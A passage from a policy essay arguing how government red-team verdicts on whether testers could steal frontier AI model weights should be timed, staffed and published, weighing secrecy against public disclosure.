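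This objection applies less to a red-team verdict than to an audit grade, because the verdict reports an event, namely whether the team reached the weights. Comparing two companies is still risky if one team had eight months and the other had eight weeks, so the verdict should state the time allowed. Long tests would be hard to staff. CISA spent eight months on its SILENTSHIELD test. Testing five developers for that long every year would take 40 team-months a year, or more than three teams working full time, and CISA has recently lost red-team contractors.

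The case for keeping results inside government is strongest while a flaw remains open. The theft of a frontier model could do lasting damage, and cleared committee staff can demand repairs, while the public can't fix anything. The design therefore withholds methods until the flaw is repaired and allows a limited delay in publishing the worst verdicts. It rules out permanent secrecy for the verdict because the Pentagon's own audit, DODIG-2020-067, found that Pentagon components did not consistently fix flaws they had learned of in private. Private pressure from Congress would also be less effective on an AI company than on a weapons programme, because Congress doesn't control the company's budget.

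One objection is that several years of coarse verdicts would still let an adversary build a profile of each company. Before the first publication, officials could check whether a red team given the draft verdicts breaks into a company's systems faster than one without them. If the verdicts clearly helped, the regulator could leave out the security level and publish only whether each company had met its repair deadlines.
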